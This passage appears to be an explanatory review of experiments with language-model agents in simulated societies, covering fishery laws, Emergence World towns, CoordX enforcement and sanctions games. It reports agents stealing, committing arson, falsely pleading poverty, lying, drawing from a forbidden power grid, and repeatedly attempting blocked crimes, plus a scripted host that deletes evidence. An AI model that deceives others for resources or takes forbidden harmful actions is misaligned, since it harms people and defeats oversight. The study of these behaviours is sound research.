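Ren and colleagues did not test reputation on a stock that regrows, where it would probably help less. Agents can refuse to trade with a cheat, but the cheat can still fish in the same lake. Ratings also work best when offenders stand out, and if all five agents take 11 tons instead of 10, they all have the same record.

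### Laws that agents write and the environment executes

Prevention avoids both difficulties because it can apply the same limit to everyone. In the main part of Rehm's experiment, agents discuss, write and vote on laws, which are short computer programs. Before the vote, the environment tests each proposal on a copy of the game and shows voters its immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round. Laws can cap catches, move savings between agents or remove an agent from the group. By default, an agent that exceeds its cap loses the entire excess.

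Rehm tried this with three lakes. All began with room for 100 tons, but two then lost capacity. The last two columns give the share of 40 runs in which the group lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved.

| Final capacity | Sustainable catch | Five agents need | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

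Laws helped when the lake could feed everyone. The most striking change was in Claude Haiku 4.5, which went from no successful runs to four out of five. The overall improvement is less certain than it looks. It would be unusual as a chance result if it were the only comparison, but not after allowing for the six that Rehm made.

In the poorest lake, no cap on catches could save all five agents, but a full lake could feed four, who need exactly the 28 tons it can supply. Agents often proposed laws to remove members, but across the three lakes, only 1.6% of these laws passed when the preview listed someone who would have to leave. In the poorest lake, 91 of 118 such proposals would have removed at least two agents at once, although a full lake required removing only one. Only one of the 91 passed, and even the agents who would have stayed rarely voted for them.

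Voters were much more likely to approve a law if it would remove an agent in a later round rather than immediately. Rehm tested this by changing only the timing of the removal in one law. Approval was 8% when the removal was immediate and the preview named the agent, and 55% when the removal came later and the preview showed nobody leaving. Two thirds of those voting on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most had understood it.

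When a single agent could enact laws without a vote, only 15% of groups in the poorest lake survived without starvation. Giving the agents more time to reason raised the figure to 27.5%, but all of those groups survived by removing members. A shared reserve of 100 tons also raised it to 27.5%, and in ten of the eleven successful runs all five agents remained. The reserve could cover the gap of 7 tons a round for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasted, if the agents passed a law to distribute it.

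Groups that removed a member did better when they acted early. All seven that first did so in the first three rounds avoided starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until the seventh round or later. Healthier groups may simply have acted sooner, but there is also an arithmetic reason to act early. The remaining four agents can live on the lake indefinitely if it is full, at 56 tons, when the fifth leaves, but if the stock has already fallen below that, their minimum catch of 28 tons shrinks it further every round.

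## Theft in simulated societies of language-model agents

The laws in Rehm's fishery ran automatically, but in the simulated towns that the company Emergence AI built in 2026, the rules against theft, violence and arson were only text in the agents' instructions. When an agent chose to commit one of these acts, the software carried it out. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compares five of these towns over 15 days. Each had ten agents with the same roles and starting conditions. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. One town had no recorded crimes, another had 683, and two of the five died out.

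### How the towns work

Each town has more than 40 locations, including a library, a town hall and a police station. The agents act through more than 120 tools, which let them walk around, talk, vote, write blogs, and hug or punch one another. Some tools work only in certain places. For example, an agent has to be at the town hall to vote on a proposal.

Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if its energy reaches zero. To recharge, it goes home and spends compute credits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits. At regular intervals, the agents present their recent achievements and vote on who deserves a grant of additional credits.

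Stealing is quicker, because an agent standing close to another can take all of its credits, up to a maximum of ten. The software then sends the thief home, where it can recharge. The victim and anyone nearby know who did it. Finding a target is easy, because every agent's instructions list where the other residents are and roughly how many credits they have.

Agents can amend the town's five-article constitution if 70% of them agree. The articles cover voting, contributions to the town and the credit economy, but none forbids theft. The prohibition appears instead in the agents' instructions, which describe stealing as illegal and risky, and in the description of the stealing tool. Agents can file complaints at the police station and vote to punish or remove one another, but no penalty is automatic.

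Each agent has three kinds of memory: a record of events, a diary, and notes on its relationships, including how much it trusts each of the other agents. The agents learn through these records, which also let an agent hold a grudge against an arsonist a week after a house is burned.

### Crime and survival

The crime totals below come from the company's own summary, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*. They count successful punches, thefts and arson attacks.

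| Town | Recorded crimes | Survivors out of 10 | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | Full run |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Full run |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | Full run |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | About 4 days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | Less than 7 days |

Newer models have since superseded all four. Even at the time, most were cheaper alternatives to their developers' best models. Akkil and colleagues chose them because running ten agents for two weeks is expensive.

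The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime, but its agents neglected their own survival and died out. They also never voted on a proposal. Counting crimes does not detect this kind of failure, just as measuring the stock did not detect it in Rehm's fishery.

A town can also survive a lot of crime. The Gemini and Grok towns both averaged about 45 crimes a day, which made up 5.3% of all actions in the Gemini town and 4.6% in the Grok town. Yet every Gemini agent survived and every Grok agent died, so the amount of crime cannot explain the difference. Theft in these towns moves credits between agents without destroying any, and grants keep adding more. Thieves can therefore persist for a long time if the agents keep earning credits and recharging.

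Akkil and colleagues' figures for individual agents add up to 237 crimes in the mixed town, of which only 24 were thefts. The rest were 158 acts of violence and 55 arson attacks. The company's summary gives a total of 352 crimes, and neither source explains the gap. The paper also gives two totals for one agent's arson attacks, 28 and 56, so small differences between towns mean little.

Crime in the mixed town levelled off in the second week. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but Emergence AI gives a simpler explanation in its summary, which is that seven of the ten agents died around that time.

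Credits were almost as unequal in the Claude town, which had no theft, as in the Gemini town. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one agent in a large group has everything, was 0.48 in the Claude town and 0.51 in the Gemini town. It was 0.59 among the three survivors of the mixed town. The usual formula gives at most 0.67 for three agents, so one of them must have held about nine tenths of the credits.

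We can't tell from any of these figures whether some agents lived off others. If two agents rob the other eight for a fortnight, that is exploitation, but a town where everyone steals from everyone can have just as many thefts without any exploitation.

### Pleading poverty

The Claude agents committed no crimes, but some of them lied to get credits. They told others they had none left and would shut down unless someone sent them one, although the town's ledger showed they still had credits to spend. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages in the Claude town, 7 in the mixed town, 4 in the Grok town and 3 in the Gemini town. The 18 messages in the Claude town came from only a handful of episodes, because an agent often sent the same plea to several others.

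The researchers used a language model to flag suspicious messages, then checked those messages against the town's records. The check was essential because the model had flagged some agents as liars when they had truthfully reported thefts and fires.

A gift obtained through a false plea is close to theft, since the giver would probably have refused if it had known the truth. False pleas could also hurt agents that are really about to run out of energy, because others have less reason to believe and help them after giving to a few liars. Akkil and colleagues do not test whether false pleas made agents less generous.

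### Whether Claude agents learned to steal

Emergence AI claims that Claude agents, though peaceful among themselves, "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town. The company suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its neighbours. Akkil and colleagues' detailed account supports this much less than the summary implies.

The mixed town had two Claude agents, called Kade and Lovely. Lovely committed no violations. Kade committed three in 4,122 actions, all against a Gemini agent called Flora. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice.

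Imitation would be worrying because it would mean bad behaviour can spread from one model to another. But if Kade had learned from its neighbours that crime was acceptable, it would probably have robbed other agents too, and kept doing it. Lovely lived among the same neighbours and might have changed in the same way. Kade also set no fires, although it had seen the effects of many.

Retaliation fits the evidence better because it explains why Kade chose Flora, why Kade acted when it did, and why its threat listed the buildings Flora had burned. Kade's behaviour can be seen as very patient reciprocity, since Flora committed 114 crimes by the paper's count. If so, Kade need not have learned any new norm. An agent that always retaliates after severe provocation would behave peacefully in the Claude town, where nobody burned its home, and occasionally steal in the mixed town.

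Scarcity is harder to rule out. Stolen credits buy energy, and most agents in the mixed town eventually died. An agent short of credits might also have preferred to steal from the neighbour it had most reason to resent. The town's ledger should show how many credits Kade had before the thefts. If Kade had plenty, scarcity is unlikely to explain them.

New runs could separate the three explanations more clearly. In one, Flora could burn other agents' buildings but never Kade's or the shared ones, so Kade could still imitate Flora but would have less reason for revenge. Another run could keep the fires and give Kade more credits than it could use.

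The Grok agents changed in the opposite direction, and by much more. Violations fell from 4.6% of their actions in the Grok town to 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that peaceful neighbours restrained them, but reciprocity could also explain the drop, again without any change in norms. Within hours of the Grok town's start, one agent punched another, which immediately punched back. A third then stole from the second, which responded with a threat. The researchers report that such chains of retaliation continued for the whole run. In the mixed town, a Grok agent that started a fight was less likely to meet another Grok agent that would fight back.

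### What one run per town can show

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the overall outcomes were similar, but they publish detailed results from only one run of each. One run is enough to show that an agent built on a model with a clean record in one town can steal in another, but not how often this happens or whether mixing the models caused it.

Kade's counterpart in the Claude town took 1,826 actions without a violation, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. If the counterpart had been as likely to offend as Kade was in the mixed town, it would still have had about a 26% chance of committing no violations. The true chance is probably higher, because the calculation treats Kade's three violations as independent when they all belonged to one quarrel. The other nine agents in the Claude town also committed no violations, which makes a real difference between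 the towns more likely. However, those agents lived together and influenced one another, so their records are not independent evidence.

The effects of model and role are also difficult to separate. Akkil and colleagues argue that crime depended on the model rather than the role, since two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 counted crimes. But the third Gemini agent committed only three crimes. Crimes made up between 0.6% and 7.8% of each Gemini agent's actions. Each agent had a different role and different neighbours, and either could have affected how often it committed crimes. To separate these effects, researchers would have to rotate the models through the roles over many runs.

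### Harmful tools and assigned roles

Critics can reasonably object that the agents did not invent theft, because their designers gave them a tool for it, along with tools for punching and arson. The instructions also suggest reasons to use these tools, listing punching and intimidation among the ways to restore "influence", one of the needs agents must maintain. They then add that physical violence is criminal. The agents in the Trading Game, by contrast, had no stealing action.

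The objection limits what the towns can show about how theft begins, but it does not explain why the towns differed, because the Claude agents had the same tools and descriptions as the other agents. Emergence World is better understood as a test of whether agents will use a forbidden option that works.

The agents may also have been role-playing. The intelligence specialist's instructions include "take what you can", and the conflict mediator's include creating conflict, by physical confrontation if necessary. The arson tool is for a "character" that is "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Every agent's instructions name the model it runs on, so a Grok agent could act as it expects Grok to act. A model that treats the town as fiction might behave differently if the credits belonged to a real customer.

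However, roles do not predict crime in any simple way. The mixed town's conflict mediator was the Gemini agent that committed only three crimes. A fairer test would keep the same actions and consequences but describe them as ordinary office work, with no characters and no instructions to provoke anyone.

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026) reports that the researchers attribute the crime to the agents having enough time to develop distinct traits. This may explain Flora's arson, which increased over the run, but it fits the Grok town poorly because five agents there had already committed violations by the end of the first day.

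Emergence AI has a commercial interest in these results. According to Verdict, it builds autonomous agents for businesses and has called for guardrails based on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software cannot do certain things. The five towns had no such guardrails, so they provide no evidence that these would work. A later re-run of the town, described in the next section, did add enforcement. The commercial interest seems to have affected the company's summary more than the data. Akkil and colleagues' paper includes the details that weaken the claim about Claude, and the company has released prompts and logs for others to check.

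A second season began on 29 June 2026, with models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral joining the original four families, according to Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026). The season also introduced unexpected events. A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, describes seven towns that ran for 16 days and faced phishing attacks and false information. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to kill another agent. Voting to remove an agent is the strongest protection these towns have against theft, but a lying agent can also use it to remove an innocent one.

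### A forbidden source of power

Kade's victim was an agent that had harmed it, but in a smaller experiment the victims were people outside the game who had done nothing to the agents and could not respond. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) placed four agents running the same model in a 13-turn game. Each agent uses one unit of power per turn and drops out when it has none left. It can draw between 0.5 and 5 units at a time from a shared battery, or 10 units from a power grid. The instructions warn that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and that using it harms people and is forbidden.

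In the version with the least power, all four agents can survive if each draws 2.5 units from the battery. In the other two versions, they start with enough power for the whole game and don't need to draw any.

Mohammadi and Yavari tested 11 models in 570 runs. Some models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost never used the grid, even when they were about to run out of power. Others used it up to 36 times in a game, even when power was plentiful. Using the grid 36 times supplies 360 units, and four agents together need only 52 for 13 turns, so survival cannot have been the reason. But in nearly half of the models, scarcity substantially increased use of the grid.

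These results make scarcity a plausible cause of theft for some models, but not all. Claude 3.5 Haiku's restraint is only weak evidence that scarcity doesn't explain Kade's thefts, because Kade ran on a later Claude model and robbing an arsonist may be easier to justify than cutting off a hospital.

The agents could also give power to one another, but hardly any did. Only half of those that obeyed the rule survived, although sharing could have saved them all. As in the GPT-5-mini town, refraining from theft was not enough to keep a group alive.

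Mohammadi and Yavari then gave each agent a guilt score, which rose when the agent used the grid, and a satisfaction score, which rose mainly when it gave power away. When a score passed a threshold, the agent's next prompt described the feeling in words. This reduced use of the grid by up to 54%. It also increased sharing by more than 1,000%, though the agents had shared almost nothing before.

### When agents can see what their neighbours have

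A thief benefits from knowing who has something worth taking and who is too weak to defend it. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, tested the effect of this information in a game of up to 40 turns. Each of 20 agents, all running GPT-5-mini, owns factories and military units and has about five neighbours. It can attack one neighbour per turn, and wins if it has more military units. Both sides then lose as many units as the defender had, and the attacker steals some of the defender's factories:

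factories stolen = the smaller of (attacker's units − defender's units) and (defender's factories)

If an agent with 8 units attacks one with 5 units and 15 factories, both lose 5 units. The attacker has 3 left and takes 3 factories. An agent that loses its last factory is out of the game.

The agents also share a biosphere, and they all lose if it runs out. Every turn, it shrinks by one unit for each polluting factory, and by one more for each military unit an agent has beyond its number of green factories. Each agent starts with 5 polluting factories, 10 green ones and 5 military units, so the group initially uses 100 units per turn. At that rate, a biosphere of 4,000 lasts 40 turns. The researchers tried starting levels from 1,000 to 10,000. They also misled the agents into believing they could restore the biosphere, when they could only slow its decline.

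In 48 of the 96 runs, agents could see their neighbours' factories and military units. These runs had almost three times as many attacks as the other 48, where agents could see only their own. However, 22.6% of the starting biosphere remained, compared with 3.5% in the other runs. The average survival rate was 55% in both groups.

Attacks rose when agents could see their neighbours' holdings because only then could they tell whether an attack would succeed and what they would gain. Those games also lasted longer, which gave agents more turns to attack and may account for part of the increase.

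The reason the biosphere did better is less obvious, and Bhandary and colleagues did not isolate it. Fighting may have helped by destroying military units on both sides, because an agent with more military units than green factories damages the biosphere. In Perolat and colleagues' apple-picking game, agents also preserved more of their stock when they could knock one another out of play.

Being able to see neighbours' holdings probably had a benefit even though the survival rates were equal. When holdings were hidden, 39 of the 48 games ended in extinction. If all the agents in those games counted as dead, the average survival rate could be at most 9/48, or 19%. The reported 55% therefore seems to include agents that were still in play when the biosphere ran out. If so, seeing neighbours' holdings left more of the survivors in games where the biosphere lasted, though it did not help more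 agents avoid elimination.

The researchers ran each combination of settings only once, with one small model, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the advantage in coexistence, where several agents last to the end and the biosphere survives, appeared at every starting level.

Further experiments, all with holdings visible, suggest that other kinds of openness can also help a group without making its members safer. When agents could announce whom they planned to attack, the share of games ending in extinction fell from 40% to 7%. But the average agent's chance of survival also fell, from 65% to 35%, and the number of attacks rose slightly. When agents could see how truthful their neighbours' past announcements had been, extinction fell from 13% of games to none, again with little effect on the amount of fighting.

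Bhandary and colleagues also showed the agents how much of the biosphere was left, and the agents then used it up more slowly and lied less often. Such information may be safer to share, because agents can learn of a shortage from it without learning whom to rob. Emergence World's designers could test the same distinction by removing the residents' approximate wealth from the agents' instructions. That might reduce theft, but it would also make it harder to tell when an agent falsely claims to be poor.

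## Reports, punishments and blocked actions in a society of agents

Agents in the original Emergence World could report a crime at the police station, but a report had no consequences for the offender. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt the town with enforcement and compared ways of protecting its residents in four studies with 79 runs. Blocking crimes worked whenever the blocking software was honest. Punishment may have restrained agents that rarely offended, but the worst offender kept committing crimes.

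Emergence AI has not released the software behind its town, so the researchers rebuilt it from the published prompts, agent profiles and logs. Their version has ten agents and 39 tools. A run lasts two or three days of game time, and each agent gets one turn an hour. All the agents run on Grok 4.20, which the researchers chose as a hard case because the original Grok town had died out within about four days. The agents can punch, intimidate, steal credits and burn buildings. Most of their crimes were intimidation, so the experiment is a better test of rule-breaking in general than of theft.

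Two of the three researchers designed CoordX, the record-keeping system they were testing, and all three designed its language for writing rules. To limit the effect of this conflict of interest, they registered their hypotheses before each study's main runs and published the data from every run.

### Prevention and deterrence

Prevention stops a forbidden action outright, whereas deterrence leaves it possible but makes it less attractive. Suppose an agent gains G from a crime and loses F if it is punished, which happens with probability p. In the standard economic account, the threat works if

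p × F > G

This formula gives doubling the penalty the same effect as doubling the chance of punishment, but Nagin's research review, *Deterrence*, concludes that the chance of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. When young people in Florida turned 18 and faced the harsher adult courts, their offending hardly fell. But in an experiment with people who owed court fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail strongly motivated them to pay.

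One reason may be that an arrest damages a person's standing with family, friends and employers, whatever the sentence. Another is that offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes, according to the US Department of Justice summary *Five Things About Deterrence* (NIJ, 2016). Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, stresses that people respond to how likely they think punishment is, which can differ from the actual likelihood.

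These findings are about the threat of punishment, which deters people much more than the experience of being punished does. Nagin reports that prison, compared with milder sanctions, either has no effect on later offending or slightly increases it.

### Signing and blocking

In CoordX, every action is a signed entry in a shared record, which shows who did what. Rules attached to the record can also reject an entry before the action takes effect. The first study tested signing and blocking separately, with three runs in each setting:

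| Setting | Average crimes per run | Average blocked attempts per run |
|---|---|---|
| No signing or blocking | 12.3 | 0 |
| Signing only | 8.7 | 0 |
| Signing and blocking | 0 | 29 |

Signing alone made no clear difference. The average number of crimes differed by 3.6 between signed and unsigned towns, but the unsigned towns ranged from 0 to 33 crimes, so the gap could easily be chance. Signing records who committed a crime, which gives an agent no reason to stop if nobody uses the record.

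In the 18 runs where CoordX banned all four crimes, it rejected all 341 attempts. The design guarantees this result as long as the software works, and the agents had no way to attack the software.

An agent called Anchor kept trying after its actions were blocked, and made 73 of the 87 blocked attempts in the first study. In another setting, the rules allowed a limited number of each crime. In one run, agents who had used up their allowance for intimidation began punching instead. A ban therefore has to cover every harmful action, including those that agents rarely use.

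Blocking crime did not keep everyone alive either. In one town without any crime, seven of the ten agents died because they ran out of energy. Banning particular tools also would not stop agents in the original town from falsely pleading poverty, because they can do that in an ordinary message.

### Reports and sanctions

For the second study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues made crime more rewarding. A punch or an act of intimidation now earned 80 points of influence, which raised an agent's pay for work, and a thief could take up to 40 credits. In two of the settings, victims and witnesses could report a crime, and the software punished the offender at once if it upheld the report. One setting relied on witnesses for proof and the other on the signed record. The totals for five runs of three days each were:

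| Setting | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine | Reports | Reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 152 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Sanctions, witness proof | 249 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Sanctions, signed record | 251 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Blocking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when there were sanctions, while Anchor committed more. Anchor's increase may be due to chance, since crimes per run with the signed record ranged from 2 to 123.

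Few victims reported crimes, because they had to walk to the police station to do so. When the third study let agents report from anywhere, the share of crimes reported rose to about a third in both settings. The software upheld 36 of 39 reports (92%) with the signed record, compared with 21 of 50 (42%) with witnesses.

Most of that gap was built into the experiment. The software upheld valid reports at random, regardless of what witnesses said. It used the rates at which police in New South Wales take legal action over similar crimes, such as 49% for intimidation and 21% for theft. With the signed record, it upheld every report that matched a real crime, and the three reports that failed did not match any. The comparison therefore shows how agents behave when proof is more or less certain, but not whether agents make reliable witnesses.

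Agents committed 118 crimes with the signed record and 154 with witnesses, and the record had fewer in four of the five pairs of runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the reduction to the agents other than Anchor. Those agents' crimes fell from 28 to 11, but the paper's totals show that Anchor's also fell, from 126 to 107, which accounts for slightly more than half of the difference. The other agents' crimes fell by a much larger proportion.

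Even their improvement may have come from the wording of the prompts rather than from better proof. Agents in one setting read that a reported crime "is always proven", and agents in the other read that it "may be proven". That difference alone could have been enough if agents respond to perceived certainty, as Tyler argues people do.

Sanctions did not stop the agents that received them. A punished agent typically offended again on its next turn, a median of one game hour later. The punished agent committed another crime after 49 of the 57 sanctions, and seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run, when little time was left to offend. Anchor received 54 of the sanctions and committed 86% of the crimes.

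Offenders also attacked agents that had reported them, 61 times in the second study and 32 times in the third. Fear of retaliation could discourage reporting, because only the reporter risks revenge. But the counts alone don't prove revenge, because Anchor committed a crime about every two hours in a town of ten agents and would have hit some of the reporters anyway. To settle the question, one could compare how often Anchor attacked the same agents before and after they reported it.

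### Whether agents can learn from punishment

Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that current agents follow their prompts and profiles more than they respond to consequences. Anchor's profile, which came from the original town, tells it to "manufacture productive conflict" and suggests physical confrontation. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as a penalty, which suggests that an agent whose goal is conflict can even see a sanction as progress.

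But the sanctions were also too weak to deter an agent that did care about influence. Intimidation earned 80 points, and the offender lost 210 if a report was upheld. Since victims and witnesses reported about a third of crimes, the expected loss with the signed record was 0.33 × 210, or about 69 points. With witnesses, 48.6% of valid reports of intimidation succeeded, so the expected loss was about 34 points. Both losses were smaller than the 80-point gain, so an agent that learned perfectly from its results would have continued.

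A larger penalty would make a better test. At 300 points, the expected loss would be about 99 with the record and 48 with witnesses. An agent that learns from its gains and losses should then give up intimidation in the first setting and continue it in the second. These agents might not respond that way, however. When the researchers removed the effects of influence in the second study, crime fell in three pairs of runs and rose in the other three, so the agents may not have been following that incentive at all.

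The failure of sanctions seems to set agents apart from people less than the researchers suggest. People who have been to prison don't reliably offend less either, and NIJ estimates that 2 to 5% of offenders commit at least half of all crimes. People do respond to the threat of getting caught, and Anchor's neighbours may have too.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, by Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), another Grok model reacted strongly to news of a penalty. The researchers had 12 models recommend a supplier to a company. The system prompt mentioned an environmental regulation, and the cheapest certified supplier charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 60% of the time. This fell to 8% when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, but rose to 92% when the prompt also mentioned that another company had been fined.

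The drop to 8% resembles a well-known result in a study of daycare centres, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because the parents saw it as a price. The rule's wording also mattered. When the prompt stated that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, Grok obeyed every time, with or without the small fine.

These were mostly single decisions based on text in the prompt, so they show that an agent can respond to a description of enforcement, not that it can learn from being punished. Evidence from repeated play is less encouraging. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a ten-round public goods game with Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. People contribute less as this game goes on, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. Teo argues that the models choose an approach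 based on the type of game and then keep to it. However, the largest model had 32 billion parameters, and stronger models may adapt better.

The simplest test for Anchor would be to remove the instruction to create conflict from its profile and change nothing else. If sanctions then worked, the instruction would be what had kept them from working. Such instructions don't always produce an offender, since the conflict mediator in the original mixed town also had them but rarely offended.

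### Guaranteed trades and a complaints court

Prevention also did better than punishment in a simulated market with a different model. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), 18 agents built on DeepSeek-V3 traded for 200 rounds. Each agent made one of three goods, losing 1 point per unit, and gained 3 points for every unit it consumed of the other two. An agent could steal by accepting another's goods and keeping its own.

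The researchers tried several protections in separate runs. In one, both sides could hand a trade to a mediator, which exchanged the goods so that neither could cheat. In another, victims could pay 1 point to bring a complaint to a court, which checked it against a public ledger. In a third, any agent could pay 1 point to take 3 points from another. To make cheating harder to contain, Ng and Shen added 16 agents that always cheated, in stages after the first 50 rounds. The honest agents' average scores were:

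| Protection | First 50 rounds | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 1,556 |
| None | 318 | 1,209 |
| Complaints court | 206 | 852 |
| Paying to punish | 189 | 685 |

Ng and Shen explain that few agents used the court because of the fee and the risk of a fine for an invalid complaint, and that agents left punishing to others. This could explain why neither protection helped, but not why both were worse than having no protection. If agents ignored the court, the market should have done about as well as one without it. The gap appeared within the first 50 rounds, before the habitual cheats arrived. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

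A successful complaint brought the victim 3 points in compensation, a profit of 2 after the fee, so the fee should not have deterred a victim that calculated carefully. Like the victims in the rebuilt town who did not walk to the police station, these agents left offenders unpunished even where proof was available.

The mediator also held up against cheats that used language models to plan their attacks. The most effective ones mentioned real trades to an honest agent and then insinuated that its partner was saving its best offers for someone else. An agent could check the trade in the ledger but not the insinuation. This tactic, together with a flood of tempting offers, lowered the honest agents' score by 13%.

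### When the enforcer cheats

The mediator was a neutral part of the software, and the agents had no reason to distrust it. But when companies send agents to deal with one another, one of the companies may also run the platform. In their fourth study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations and let the organisation that included Anchor act as host. The host blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged all reports.

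In some runs, a dishonest host let its own agents commit crimes and deleted the evidence. Every four hours, it also had one of its agents falsely accuse a member of another organisation. The researchers scripted this cheating, so the study does not show whether agents would think of it themselves.

They compared the host with an arrangement in which every organisation checked the shared record for itself. An action took effect only if all the organisations other than the agent's own approved it. A report succeeded only if all those other than the accused's own found the crime in the record. Each setting had five runs:

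| Who enforces the rules | Crimes | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | None made |
| Dishonest host | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| All organisations, all honest | 0 | None made |
| All organisations, one dishonest | 0 | 0 of 55 |

The dishonest host upheld none of the 42 genuine complaints and punished an innocent agent for each of the 55 false ones. Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against members of its own organisation. The host dismissed those members' complaints too, even though they were on its side.

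The central platform worked as well as the shared record when the host was honest. The shared record worked better only when the host cheated, but outsiders may be unable to detect cheating.

It may also have weaknesses that the study did not test. If every other organisation has to approve an action, a dishonest organisation could presumably stop the town's work by rejecting what honest agents do. Two colluding organisations might also convict an innocent member of the third, since the accused's own organisation has no say.

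The victims kept reporting crimes when their complaints failed and did not strike back, although the researchers had expected them to do one or the other: stop reporting or retaliate. Agents in the two honest organisations made 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, when they suffered about twice as many crimes. They tried to attack the dishonest organisation's members about as often as they did under an honest host, and nobody proposed removing any of those members from the town.

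This is weaker evidence that the agents could not adapt than it seems. Their prompts stated throughout that "a reported crime is proven from the record" and that the software blocked crimes. An agent that believed its prompt had good reason to keep reporting crimes instead of trying to hit back. The runs also lasted only two days, so the agents had little time to notice a pattern and organise a vote. A fairer test would omit those assurances and run for longer.

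### Choosing a group with sanctions

The residents of the rebuilt town could not choose whether to live under sanctions, but people who can choose often come to accept them. Giberson's *Punish or Perish?* describes an experiment in which most people were reluctant at first to join a group whose members could punish one another. Over time everyone joined it and cooperated, leaving the group without sanctions empty.

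In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents a similar choice. Seven agents running the same model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent picks a group, with or without sanctions, and decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplies each group's contributions by 1.6 and divides them equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, an agent can then spend a token to give another agent 1 token or to take 3 away.

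If all seven join the same group and six contribute everything, the seventh gains about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing. If the other six each spend one token to punish it, the seventh loses 18. Punishment can therefore make free-riding unprofitable even when each punisher spends little.

The table shows how often agents chose the group with sanctions, how much they contributed on average, and how often they were free-riders, meaning they contributed 5 tokens or fewer. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

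| Model | Reasoning model | Chose sanctions | Contribution | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 100% | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 42.9% | 9.3 | 7.2% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 70.5% | 12.6 | 29.5% |
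| o1-preview | Yes | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% |

Reasoning models generally contributed less and were more likely to avoid sanctions, but only o1-mini did both consistently. o3-mini with medium effort always chose the group with sanctions and never free-rode. The figures for o1-preview and o3-mini with high effort come from a single run each. All these models are old by late-2026 standards, so the results don't show how current reasoning models behave.

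It is also unclear how much the sanctions contributed to cooperation. People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded. Every model did the opposite, and GPT-4o agents hardly punished. GPT-4o mini spent about two fifths of its rounds in the group without sanctions and still never free-rode. Cooperative models may simply prefer a group where they can reward others. Assigning agents to a group at random would show whether sanctions make them contribute more.

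The free-riders did not do well by avoiding sanctions. The written reasoning from o1-mini included the argument that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff in a group that could not punish it. But the other agents ran the same model and mostly reached the same conclusion. The o1-mini agents earned an average of 39.8 tokens per round, slightly less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed, punished or rewarded. GPT-4o agents earned an average of 48.1.

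## Robots that evolved to hide the location of food

An agent can protect what it has found by keeping quiet, without needing a court, mediator or vote. Bhandary and colleagues' agents attacked their neighbours more often when they could see what those neighbours owned. Even when nobody attacks, giving away information can hurt an agent by drawing more competitors to the same food. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) simulated robots that first gave away the location of food by accident and then evolved to hide it, though never completely.

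### Ten robots and room for eight

The robots forage in groups of ten on a square floor 3 metres wide. A food source stands towards one corner and a poison source towards the opposite one. Both glow red, so a robot can tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each one and sensing its colour. A robot gains a point for every time step it spends at the food and loses one for every step at the poison. A trial lasts 1,200 steps. At most eight robots fit around the food at once, and they sometimes push one another away from it.

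Each robot also has a ring of blue lights that the others can see with their cameras. Shining the light carries no penalty. A neural network with 33 connections controls the robot's tracks and light, and 33 genes set the strengths of those connections. The robots don't learn during their lives, so their behaviour changes only from one generation to the next.

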